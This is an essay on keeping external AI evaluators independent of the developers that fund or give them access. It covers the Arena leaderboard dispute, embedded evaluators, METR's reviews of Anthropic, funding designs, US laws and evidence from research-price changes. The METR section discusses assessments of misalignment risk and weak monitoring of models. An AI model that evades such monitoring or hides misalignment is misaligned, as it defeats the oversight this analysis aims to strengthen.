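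Arena replied that its policy was public, that any developer could test as many versions as it wanted, and that it published a score only for the version a developer actually released. It also disputed some of the paper's figures and objected that a simulation had treated differences between versions as luck when some versions were really better. This objection is fair, because choosing the best of several different models is a normal part of development. New votes after the launch should also gradually correct a score that was high by luck. But even when every developer is allowed to test privately, large developers benefit more because they can afford to build more versions.

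The rule that a score should belong to a released model failed in at least one case. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below thirtieth. Arena changed its policy and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

The dispute shows that an evaluator can give developers an advantage without selling them better scores. Arena needed new models to attract voters, and developers wanted Arena's votes. Arena's critics had interests of their own, since several worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking. The paper did not test whether Arena treated developers better when they gave it more access or money, so it cannot show how much Arena's dependence on developers affected its rules.

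### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies promised embedded evaluators, whose near-employee access lets them observe a model during training, inspect internal safeguards and talk to staff. Apollo Research, a testing group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and stood to gain from the idea, but that does not affect whether its argument about timing is correct.

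Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, equivalent to 200,000 standard research grants. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that it will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a finding that discouraged customers from using AI could hurt the rest of its business.

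A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for a team from METR. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and listed financial and operational dependence as further threats to independence. Embedded evaluators will find operational dependence hard to avoid, because they work on the company's systems under its security rules.

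Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that such secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

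One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but also make the evaluators more dependent on that company and less able to compare it with others. A second proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from speaking frankly to them.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. The newest firms, which have the least standing to object, therefore have the weakest rights. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed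 secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under the terms Apollo made public, six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

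The terms are stricter about publishing what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a far larger financial interest in that company than any fee would suggest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

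These agreements are too new to show whether embedding makes reports more favourable. The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources and describes negotiating positions rather than final contracts, but it shows that publication rights were still under negotiation even after both chief executives had publicly promised independence.

### METR's critical reviews of Anthropic

METR is funded mainly by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free model access and computing credits. This policy avoids the conflict of interest that a fee would create, but METR still depends on the companies for access. It has criticised Anthropic several times despite this dependence.

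METR's relationship with Anthropic goes back at least to October 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts Anthropic had supplied, including an unredacted one. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of models automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions and listed the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed after contact with the company.

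The October 2026 review was also critical. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

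The review's statement of scope does not identify who paid for it, but if METR followed its usual policy, its donors paid and Anthropic supplied only the material. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR reports that during Anthropic's check it changed some wording and points of method, but none of its conclusions.

The next assessment had better formal terms but revealed less of its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk and say whether these depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a companion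 paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The October and November reviews show why readers should look at how a company used its rights as well as what rights it had. In October, Anthropic had a veto but did not change the text. In November, it allowed METR's conclusions but removed much of the evidence for them. Its reason may well be genuine, because details of how a company speeds up its research would interest any competitor, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for how well the removed evidence supports its conclusions.

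Some critics think METR is too close to AI companies for its criticism of them to be conclusive. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Refusing fees does not remove these ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite a related worry that evaluators and developers who move in the same circles may share blind spots about which risks matter.

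In both the October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A sceptic could argue that bias affected the wording, putting a reassuring headline above a critical text. But the risk may simply have been low. To tell which explanation is right, we would need a second evaluator who had the same evidence and didn't need Anthropic's goodwill. No such evaluator has published a parallel review.

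METR's record disproves the strongest version of the critics' claim, that evaluators who depend on a company for access cannot criticise it in public. It cannot show how often other evaluators hold back, because there is no record of the papers they chose not to write. METR is also unusually well protected, because journalists would notice if Anthropic cut off its access after a critical review. A doctoral student has no such protection. If the student's second application for credits goes unanswered, and the scheme never explains its decisions, the student cannot tell whether the first paper was the reason.

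## Keeping the evaluator independent of the company that pays

The weaker safeguards for evaluators leave the developer in control of the money but make its influence easier to see. The stronger ones take away its power to choose the evaluator, set the payment or end the relationship, but they cost more, and the strongest may need a law. For example, a doctoral student whose second application goes unanswered would be better protected if the developer had to give reasons, and better still if someone else made the decision.

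### Disclosure, registered plans and the right to publish

Disclosing credits and fees takes an evaluator less than an hour. Readers can then look harder at the choices the developer might have influenced, such as which rival model the evaluator picked for comparison. Disclosure does not change those choices, because declaring a grant does not remove the fear of losing it. Disclosure also fails when it is late, as it was with FrontierMath, or vague. The statement that a developer "supported" the work could mean $500 in credits or half of the evaluating firm's income.

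Registering a test plan in advance makes it harder for an evaluator to alter the evaluation after seeing the results, for example by dropping a comparison that the model lost. Kalkar and colleagues want the plan to name the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator would have to justify any later change, and the report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

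A registered plan takes time to write, makes it harder to follow up surprises, and does not help if it is biased towards the developer. Secret trial runs are also much easier with an API than with a drug. In an afternoon, an evaluator can put 1,000 short questions to a model for about $12, see how it does, and then register whichever version of the test gave the preferred answer. The account's usage record would show the earlier requests, so a registry could ask for that record from the day the credits arrived.

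A written right to publish removes the developer's veto. Negotiating one takes some legal time, and a small team may lack the bargaining power to get it. Even with this right, a nervous evaluator may choose not to publish, and the developer may still redact the evidence, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company dispute a finding but keep any unresolved dispute in the record.

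They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. In their example, Michigan state auditors asked the state's unemployment insurance agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency relied on an outside software company for such requests and failed to supply complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

### Limits on income and ownership

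A cap on the share of income from any one developer reduces an evaluation firm's fear of losing a client. With a 20% cap, a firm needs at least five clients. But there are few large developers. Under a 15% cap, a firm that earned the maximum from each of six large developers would still have to find 10% of its income elsewhere. New firms, which often start with a single client, would need a few years' exemption.

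Caps also favour big consultancies. A company the size of Accenture could take hundreds of millions of dollars a year from one developer and stay under the limit, even if its evaluation team depended completely on that developer. Applying the cap to the evaluation unit as well as the whole company would deal with this. The cap should also count free access at its list price, or a developer could replace a $100,000 fee with $100,000 in credits that the evaluator would otherwise have bought. A cap does not reduce an evaluator's dependence on a developer for access that only the developer can supply.

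Shares create a more direct conflict. If an evaluator owns $100,000 of a developer's stock and a damaging report cuts the price by 5%, the evaluator loses $5,000, five times the usual research grant. Stosz and colleagues (2025) proposed operating conditions for independent evaluation, which Kalkar and colleagues build on. One condition would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold equity. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not cover shares held through an investment fund or the hope of a job at the company.

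The other conditions concern access and time. Stosz and colleagues wanted evaluators to see a system's intermediate states as well as its final output. They reported that developers had withheld information and demanded very fast results. A short deadline, like a low rate limit, can lead evaluators to drop the longest tasks.

Kalkar and colleagues add a rule from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, since that work may be worth more than the audit. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator that found a fault could not charge the developer to fix it. But developers would lose the advice of the people who know the fault best.

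### Passing credits through an intermediary

When an intermediary such as a university or a public agency awards the credits, a researcher who publishes a paper criticising a developer does not have to ask that developer for more credits. If the intermediary also holds the accounts, the developer sees the requests sent to the model but not the researcher's name. The intermediary needs staff to run the scheme, and it becomes responsible if a recipient misuses an account.

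The main weakness is that the intermediary needs the next donation. A foundation that relies on one developer for its credits has a reason to avoid that developer's best-known critics, so the foundation, instead of the researcher, has to worry about offending the developer. A multi-year donation that the developer cannot withdraw would help. Meta paid for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust employs the board members, and a separate set of trustees must agree before it ends a member's contract. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

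Cash would be a better asset to hold in a trust than credits, because credits have value only while the developer honours them. An intermediary with cash could also buy access at the public price from any company, including one that refused to take part.

### Pooled funds, levies and random assignment

In a pooled fund, several developers contribute money and a separate administrator pays the evaluators, so no evaluator's fee comes from the company under test. Companies can leave a voluntary fund or threaten to leave. A compulsory levy removes that threat, but it needs legislation and a body to collect it. A levy of 0.01% on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million, enough for about 40 tests the size of AutoformBench.

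Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund and point to two American precedents. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Public companies and stockbrokers pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors. A company cannot save money under either arrangement by complaining about its reviewer.

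Under this design, developers would pay into the fund in advance, according to how much work their models required. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans. A committee would first reject bids from evaluators without the necessary expertise, staff or security, then compare prices among the rest. The developer could object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

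Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. This is one of the most useful features because it lets someone check a suspicious result without first persuading the developer to pay.

In this design, the administrator would have its own governing board but sit inside the body that licenses evaluators, so a company that gained influence over that body might affect both who qualifies and who gets paid. Most of the institutions the design relies on do not exist yet. Competitive bidding also still gives evaluators a reason to please whoever selects them, though that would now be a committee instead of the company.

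Random assignment is a stronger safeguard. The administrator draws a name from the qualified evaluators, which stops developers from choosing a lenient one and evaluators from winning work through leniency. However, a draw might send a biologist to test a model's hacking skills. Drawing within each specialism solves that problem, but if only two firms in a specialism qualify, the developer will soon know both well. An assigned evaluator may also go easy on a company that could later hire it as an adviser, so random assignment works better alongside the ban on selling other services.

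### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, using all 473 plants eligible for audit in two heavily polluted industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supports evaluations of public programmes, 233 plants entered the new system and 240 stayed in the old one as a control group.

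Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. Auditors were paid from a central pool, and their flat fee was set in advance, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency back-checked their work by revisiting a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

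The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were usually higher. In the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and they wrongly passed a much smaller share of plants. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants in the new system cut their pollution in response.

This is stronger evidence than the medical studies of sponsorship because plants were assigned to the new system at random, so honest plants could not opt into it. The back-checks also let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

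However, the experiment tested the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors may have become honest mainly because they expected a back-check, in which case central payment alone would have achieved little. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the bonus either, because auditors also had more experience of the new system by the second year. The Gujarat results therefore do not show that an AI scheme with a central fund but no back-checks would work.

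### What carries over to AI

Central payment carries over most easily to AI evaluation, provided the fee covers the work. If a fund pays too little, evaluators will do fewer runs, just as a badly paid pollution auditor might skip measurements.

Random assignment carries over less well to AI evaluation. Measuring a pollutant is a standard job that many auditors can do, but Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. A random draw might therefore still pick someone with close ties to the company.

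Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an evaluation, suit black-box tests of a fixed version with automatic scoring. Suppose an evaluator reports two harmful actions in 200 agent runs, and a second team repeats the test and finds 14. If both teams tested the same model in the same way, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The repeat would cost $368 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. If the administrator repeats a random 10% of evaluations, an evaluator who slants one report has a 10% chance of having it checked. An evaluator who slants five has a 41% chance that at least one is checked (1 − 0.9⁵), though whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty.

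A review that rests on judgement is harder to check. To repeat METR's assessments of Anthropic, a second team would need the same confidential documents and interviews, which would add cost and create another way for secrets to leak. Kalkar and colleagues suggest quality reviews of finished evaluations, some picked at random and others because the stakes are high or someone has made a credible complaint. They also suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' normal work to see how well evaluators perform when they don't know they are being checked.

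The accuracy bonus works only where someone can establish the right answer. For pollution, a second reading does this fairly well. Nobody has an equivalent reading for whether a model would deceive its users, so a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward evaluators for guessing the checker's answer.

Gujarat's plants also had to meet a legal standard. No such standard covers most of the behaviour that AI evaluators study, so a more truthful report may not lead the developer to change anything.

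There are too few large developers to repeat the experiment by dividing companies into two groups, but it might be possible to divide releases instead. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so six companies would produce some 36 releases a year. A fund could assign evaluators to a random half of the releases, let the companies choose evaluators for the rest, and have another team repeat a sample of the evaluations from both groups. The comparison would be imperfect, because the same few evaluators would probably work in both groups and would know which was which.

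Researchers with free credits choose their own questions, so assigning each one a model at random would turn them into contractors. A credit scheme can borrow other parts of the Gujarat design. It could award grants by lottery, and if it gave out 100 grants of $1,000, it could set aside another $10,000 to repeat ten of the studies.

### Who chooses and who pays in the United States

None of the three main American arrangements uses a central fund or assigns auditors. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency recognise qualified evaluators as "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but not on terms that tie payment to the result. The agency must also consider whether they are free of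 "operational or management dependence" on the company. This requirement could be a problem for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and on its systems. The law does not specify whether free API credits count as payment.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and selection criteria, with help from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation, although Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as one. GovBuddy's summary is also out of date, since it describes a new commission and a fee structure that are not in the final law.

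Under the drafts compared in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

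Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set training size to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", and the audit provisions do not limit how much of its income an auditor may earn from one client.

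The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety and reporting duties, which concern catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. The developer must let auditors see whatever they reasonably need, but may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The auditor must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, so outsiders can at least see who did the work.

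The White House accord is the loosest of the three. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments that Stan lists from the White House statement include no rule on fees, independence or publication.

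| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | No, but six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may, at market rates | The developer | Presumably the developer |
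| Can pay depend on the result? | No | No | No rule in the dated commitments |
| What must the public see? | No audit report | A summary and a redacted report | No rule in the dated commitments |

A ban on paying for results stops the crudest form of influence, but Gujarat's auditors had an incentive to please their clients even without a clause tying pay to results, because each plant could replace them the following year. Developers in California and Illinois can also switch auditors. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance services, saw a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Stricter standards could bring Schellman business, but the question is reasonable because none of the dated commitments provides for anyone to check an auditor's work.

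Other laws and bills are at an earlier stage. Connecticut has a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A second California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate federal draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would stop developers from using lawsuits to silence critical evaluators, but it would also protect careless evaluators.

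### Donations and government grants

An evaluator funded by philanthropy, as METR is, doesn't need a fee from the developer, but donors have interests too. A donor may own shares in an AI company, or may care so much about catastrophic risks that the evaluators it funds neglect everyday ones such as biased hiring. An evaluator that expects to need another grant may also avoid findings that undermine the donor's cause. The evaluator should therefore disclose its large donors and, where it knows them, their holdings in AI companies, just as it would disclose a fee.

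The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, gives research grants from pooled money. This makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but no less dependent on the industry. Competing developers may still share an interest in research that makes regulation look unnecessary.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. To keep its work independent of both, the institute has one committee oversee the research and another review it, and each works independently of the sponsors and of the other committee. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same separation between funders and reviewers for AI. AI evaluation is a small field, so finding enough experts for two committees may be difficult.

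Government grants can support work that neither companies nor donors want. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) urged the EU and its member states to build up a supply of evaluators through grants and competitions, backed by an accreditation scheme. They also argued that large developers could easily afford outside assessment, given what they spend on training.

Governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI systems and want AI companies to invest in their countries. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds outside research, has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for early access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. A new government can also change a public funder's priorities or cut its budget. An evaluator funded by a foundation, a government and several developers is safer than one with a single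 source, because it could keep operating if it lost any one of them.

### A disclosure statement for a study run on free credits

A useful disclosure statement describes the evaluator's relationships with the developer, including amounts and dates. It also reports any blocked requests and any changes the developer asked for, because either could have altered the findings. A pending application matters more than an old grant, since the developer can still refuse it. The example below is for an invented study of financial advice, in which each request costs 1.2 cents on one model and 0.6 cents on the other.

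> Developer A gave us $1,000 in API credits through its research programme on 11 January 2027, and we spent $540 of this on the study. Our university paid $240 to run the main test on Developer B's model, and also paid for 60 hours of scoring. Neither company paid us a fee. We chose the question. We told Developer A in our application that we would test whether its model gives worse advice to poorer customers, but we did not include the test questions. Under the terms of the credits, Developer A may store our requests for 30 days and may not train on them. We sent 5,000 pilot requests to Developer A's model before registering our plan on 1 March, and left them out of the results. Between 8 and 12 March we sent 40,000 requests to each model, using fixed versions that we name in the methods section. Developer A's filters blocked 212 requests, all of them about high-interest loans, and we report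 these as missing. We changed the plan once and explain why in the appendix. Developer A had no right to approve this paper. We sent it a draft on 5 April and it asked for two changes. We corrected our description of its filters, but declined to remove the gap between richer and poorer customers from the abstract. One of us was an intern at Developer A in 2024. Another has applied to the same programme for a further $1,000 and expects a decision in June. No author, and nobody in an author's immediate family, owns shares in either company. Our questions, replies and scoring code are public, apart from 400 unused questions that we kept back for testing later models.

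## Testing whether cheaper access produces more evaluations

If every study done with free credits carried a disclosure statement like the one above, anyone could count those studies. The count would not show how many of them happened because of the credits, since some researchers would have done the work anyway. Measuring the effect means finding out what the same people would have done without the credits.

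### What a count of papers leaves out

Suppose a scheme gives $1,000 in credits to each of 100 people, and 30 of them publish an evaluation that acknowledges the scheme. That is about $3,300 per published evaluation. If 20 of those 30 people would have published anyway, by paying the bill themselves, finding another funder or testing a cheaper model, the credits produced ten additional evaluations at $10,000 each.

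Comparing recipients with rejected applicants can make credits look more effective than they are, because programmes try to pick people who will do good work. Suppose experienced applicants publish 40% of the time and inexperienced ones 10% of the time, with or without credits. If 80% of recipients are experienced but only 20% of rejected applicants are, then 34% of recipients will publish, compared with 16% of rejected applicants. The credits will appear to have roughly doubled the publication rate even though they had no effect.

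Comparing the years before and after a scheme opened would also mislead. Interest in testing AI models has grown for many reasons, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen about fivefold a year on some tests. Either change could raise the number of evaluations without any grants.

Acknowledgements are an unreliable way to count subsidised evaluations. The African-language test IrokoBench had five sources of support, and if all five counted it, their combined total would include it five times. Other recipients forget to thank anyone, or spend their credits on a pilot that produces no paper.

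OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme descriptions lack even this imperfect count, giving no number of grants, projects or papers. Both companies could easily produce one, since they hold the applications and usage records. OpenAI asks people who apply again for a progress report, but that leaves out everyone who gave up. For the National AI Research Resource, the total number of projects would be a poor measure of evaluation, because the scheme also supplies supercomputer time and cloud computing to many sciences. Someone would have to pick out the projects that tested a commercial model.

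### Cheaper access to engineered mice

The closest causal evidence comes from other fields in which a research tool suddenly became cheaper. One such tool was genetically altered mice, which biologists use to study cancer and other diseases. DuPont, an American chemical company, controlled the patents on two methods of making them, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted these mice had to buy a costly licence and report their progress to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, persuaded DuPont to accept a one-page form and a small fee instead.

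*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared the affected mice with others to which access had not changed. Researchers who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so the number of citations is a rough measure of how many studies used the mouse. The sample consisted of 2,171 such papers (Aghion, 2016, *Économie de la science*, lecture slides). The agreements covered the mice in 130 of them. The other 2,041 introduced mice that scientists had made by a different method or bred from natural mutations.

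After the agreements, yearly citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the rest. The increase was 22% in the early years and 43% later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by lab heads who had not cited that mouse before rose by 38%, while the 14% rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The new studies also covered more varied subjects, and citations containing keywords new for that mouse rose by 26%.

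Citations to the affected mice might have been rising faster anyway, so the economists also ran a version of the analysis that allowed for a separate trend in those citations. They found no sign that the citations had been growing faster before the agreements. In this version, the immediate increase shrank to about 15%, with weaker statistical support, but citations then grew by an extra 5% a year. The effect therefore seems real, but it arrived more slowly than the 30% average suggests.

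DuPont dropped its yearly reporting requirement and its high charges at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of easier terms. Citations rose by 27% for Onco mice, which a non-profit supplier was already distributing despite DuPont's restrictions, and by 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get. With only 28 Cre-lox papers in the sample, the gap may be due to chance, but a subsidy for AI evaluators would probably achieve less where they already have another way to get the access they need.

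### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat, a NASA programme, has collected images of the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government transferred it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) reports that a typical study of how places change over time needed at least six images. The minimum cost of such a study therefore fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of the images.

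Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many more usable images than others. Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and split them into well-covered and poorly covered halves by the number of good images from before 1985. Cheaper images should help research on the well-covered half more, since there were more images to buy. They then matched about 24,000 Landsat publications to the places studied.

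After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered blocks rose roughly threefold relative to the others, though from a low base, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. Landsat papers also grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, so a general boom in the subject does not explain the result.

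Researchers with fewer resources accounted for most of the growth. Publications rose more at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and more in poorer countries than in rich ones. Teams with no previous Landsat user were the first to study 3,982 places with the images, compared with 1,965 for teams that included an experienced user. Newcomers wrote more papers, and each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also tended to study places closer to home. Outside the United States, they worked an average of 3,196 km from the new places, while established users would have been 5,799 km away.

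Nagaraj and colleagues treat the figures on new places as descriptive, not as proof of cause. Still, the figures suggest that a count of AI evaluations might miss part of a scheme's effect. Researchers brought in from Nairobi or Lagos, for example, might add few papers to the total but account for a large share of those on Kiswahili or Yoruba.

### The end of free Twitter data

Twitter provides a test of the opposite change, a rise in price. For years researchers could collect millions of posts a day through its API for free. In February 2023 the company, now called X, began charging. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), $100 a month bought 10,000 posts. The highest level of access cost $42,000 a month.

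Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases for studies that had used Twitter data. They found 27,453, and the yearly number grew until 2023, when it fell by 13%. But they made the count on 12 December 2023, before the databases had added the year's last papers. A later version of the paper, with data to the end of 2024, shows a 0.6% rise in 2023 and a 13% fall in 2024. This timing makes more sense, because many papers published in 2023 would have used data collected before Twitter began charging for access.

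The study has no comparison group, so any estimate of the loss depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Output in 2024 was about 12% lower than in 2022. If output had kept growing at 25% a year, the median rate from 2006 to 2022, there would have been 56% more papers in 2024 than in 2022. The actual number was 44% below that level. The 44% figure is probably too high, since a field seldom keeps growing at its early pace. Twitter's change of owner may also have made the platform less interesting to study, or made some researchers unwilling to use it.

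The number of Twitter papers could fall without an equal fall in research, because a team that switched to another platform may have published as much as before. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers and journalists, surveyed 167 people affected by the changes, who reported more than 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to another platform. Reddit was the most popular alternative, followed by TikTok and YouTube. The survey cannot show what share of all Twitter research suffered, because people with a damaged project had more reason to answer.

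There is less evidence on who dropped out. A scientist writing in Fortune (2023) expected the charges to most affect doctoral students and others on small fixed budgets, while researchers at large universities with grants in the millions could probably pay. This is plausible and resembles the Landsat result, but Murtfeldt and colleagues sorted papers by discipline, not by the authors' country or budget, so their count cannot confirm it.

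### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers who don't get free credits can still buy them, whereas biologists without a licence for Cre-lox mice had no easy alternative. API credits are therefore more like the Onco mice, and giving them away may have a smaller effect.

The sums also differ, since the 1995 price cut saved $11,400 on a typical Landsat study, more than 11 times the standard AI research grant. Free credits would hardly affect whether someone runs a question-and-answer study that costs a few dollars. They are more likely to matter for a $900 test of agents, which a professor with a grant can afford but a student often can't.

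The owner of a satellite image can keep it indefinitely and copy it for colleagues, whereas tokens can be used only once. Evaluators can share the replies they saved, but those lose much of their value when a newer model comes out. The mouse agreements took several years to have their largest effect, and most AI models would have left the market by then.

All three changes applied to everyone in the field, but a credit grant helps only people who hear about the scheme, apply and win. So the studies are better evidence of the effect of a general cut in API prices for researchers than of a few hundred grants.

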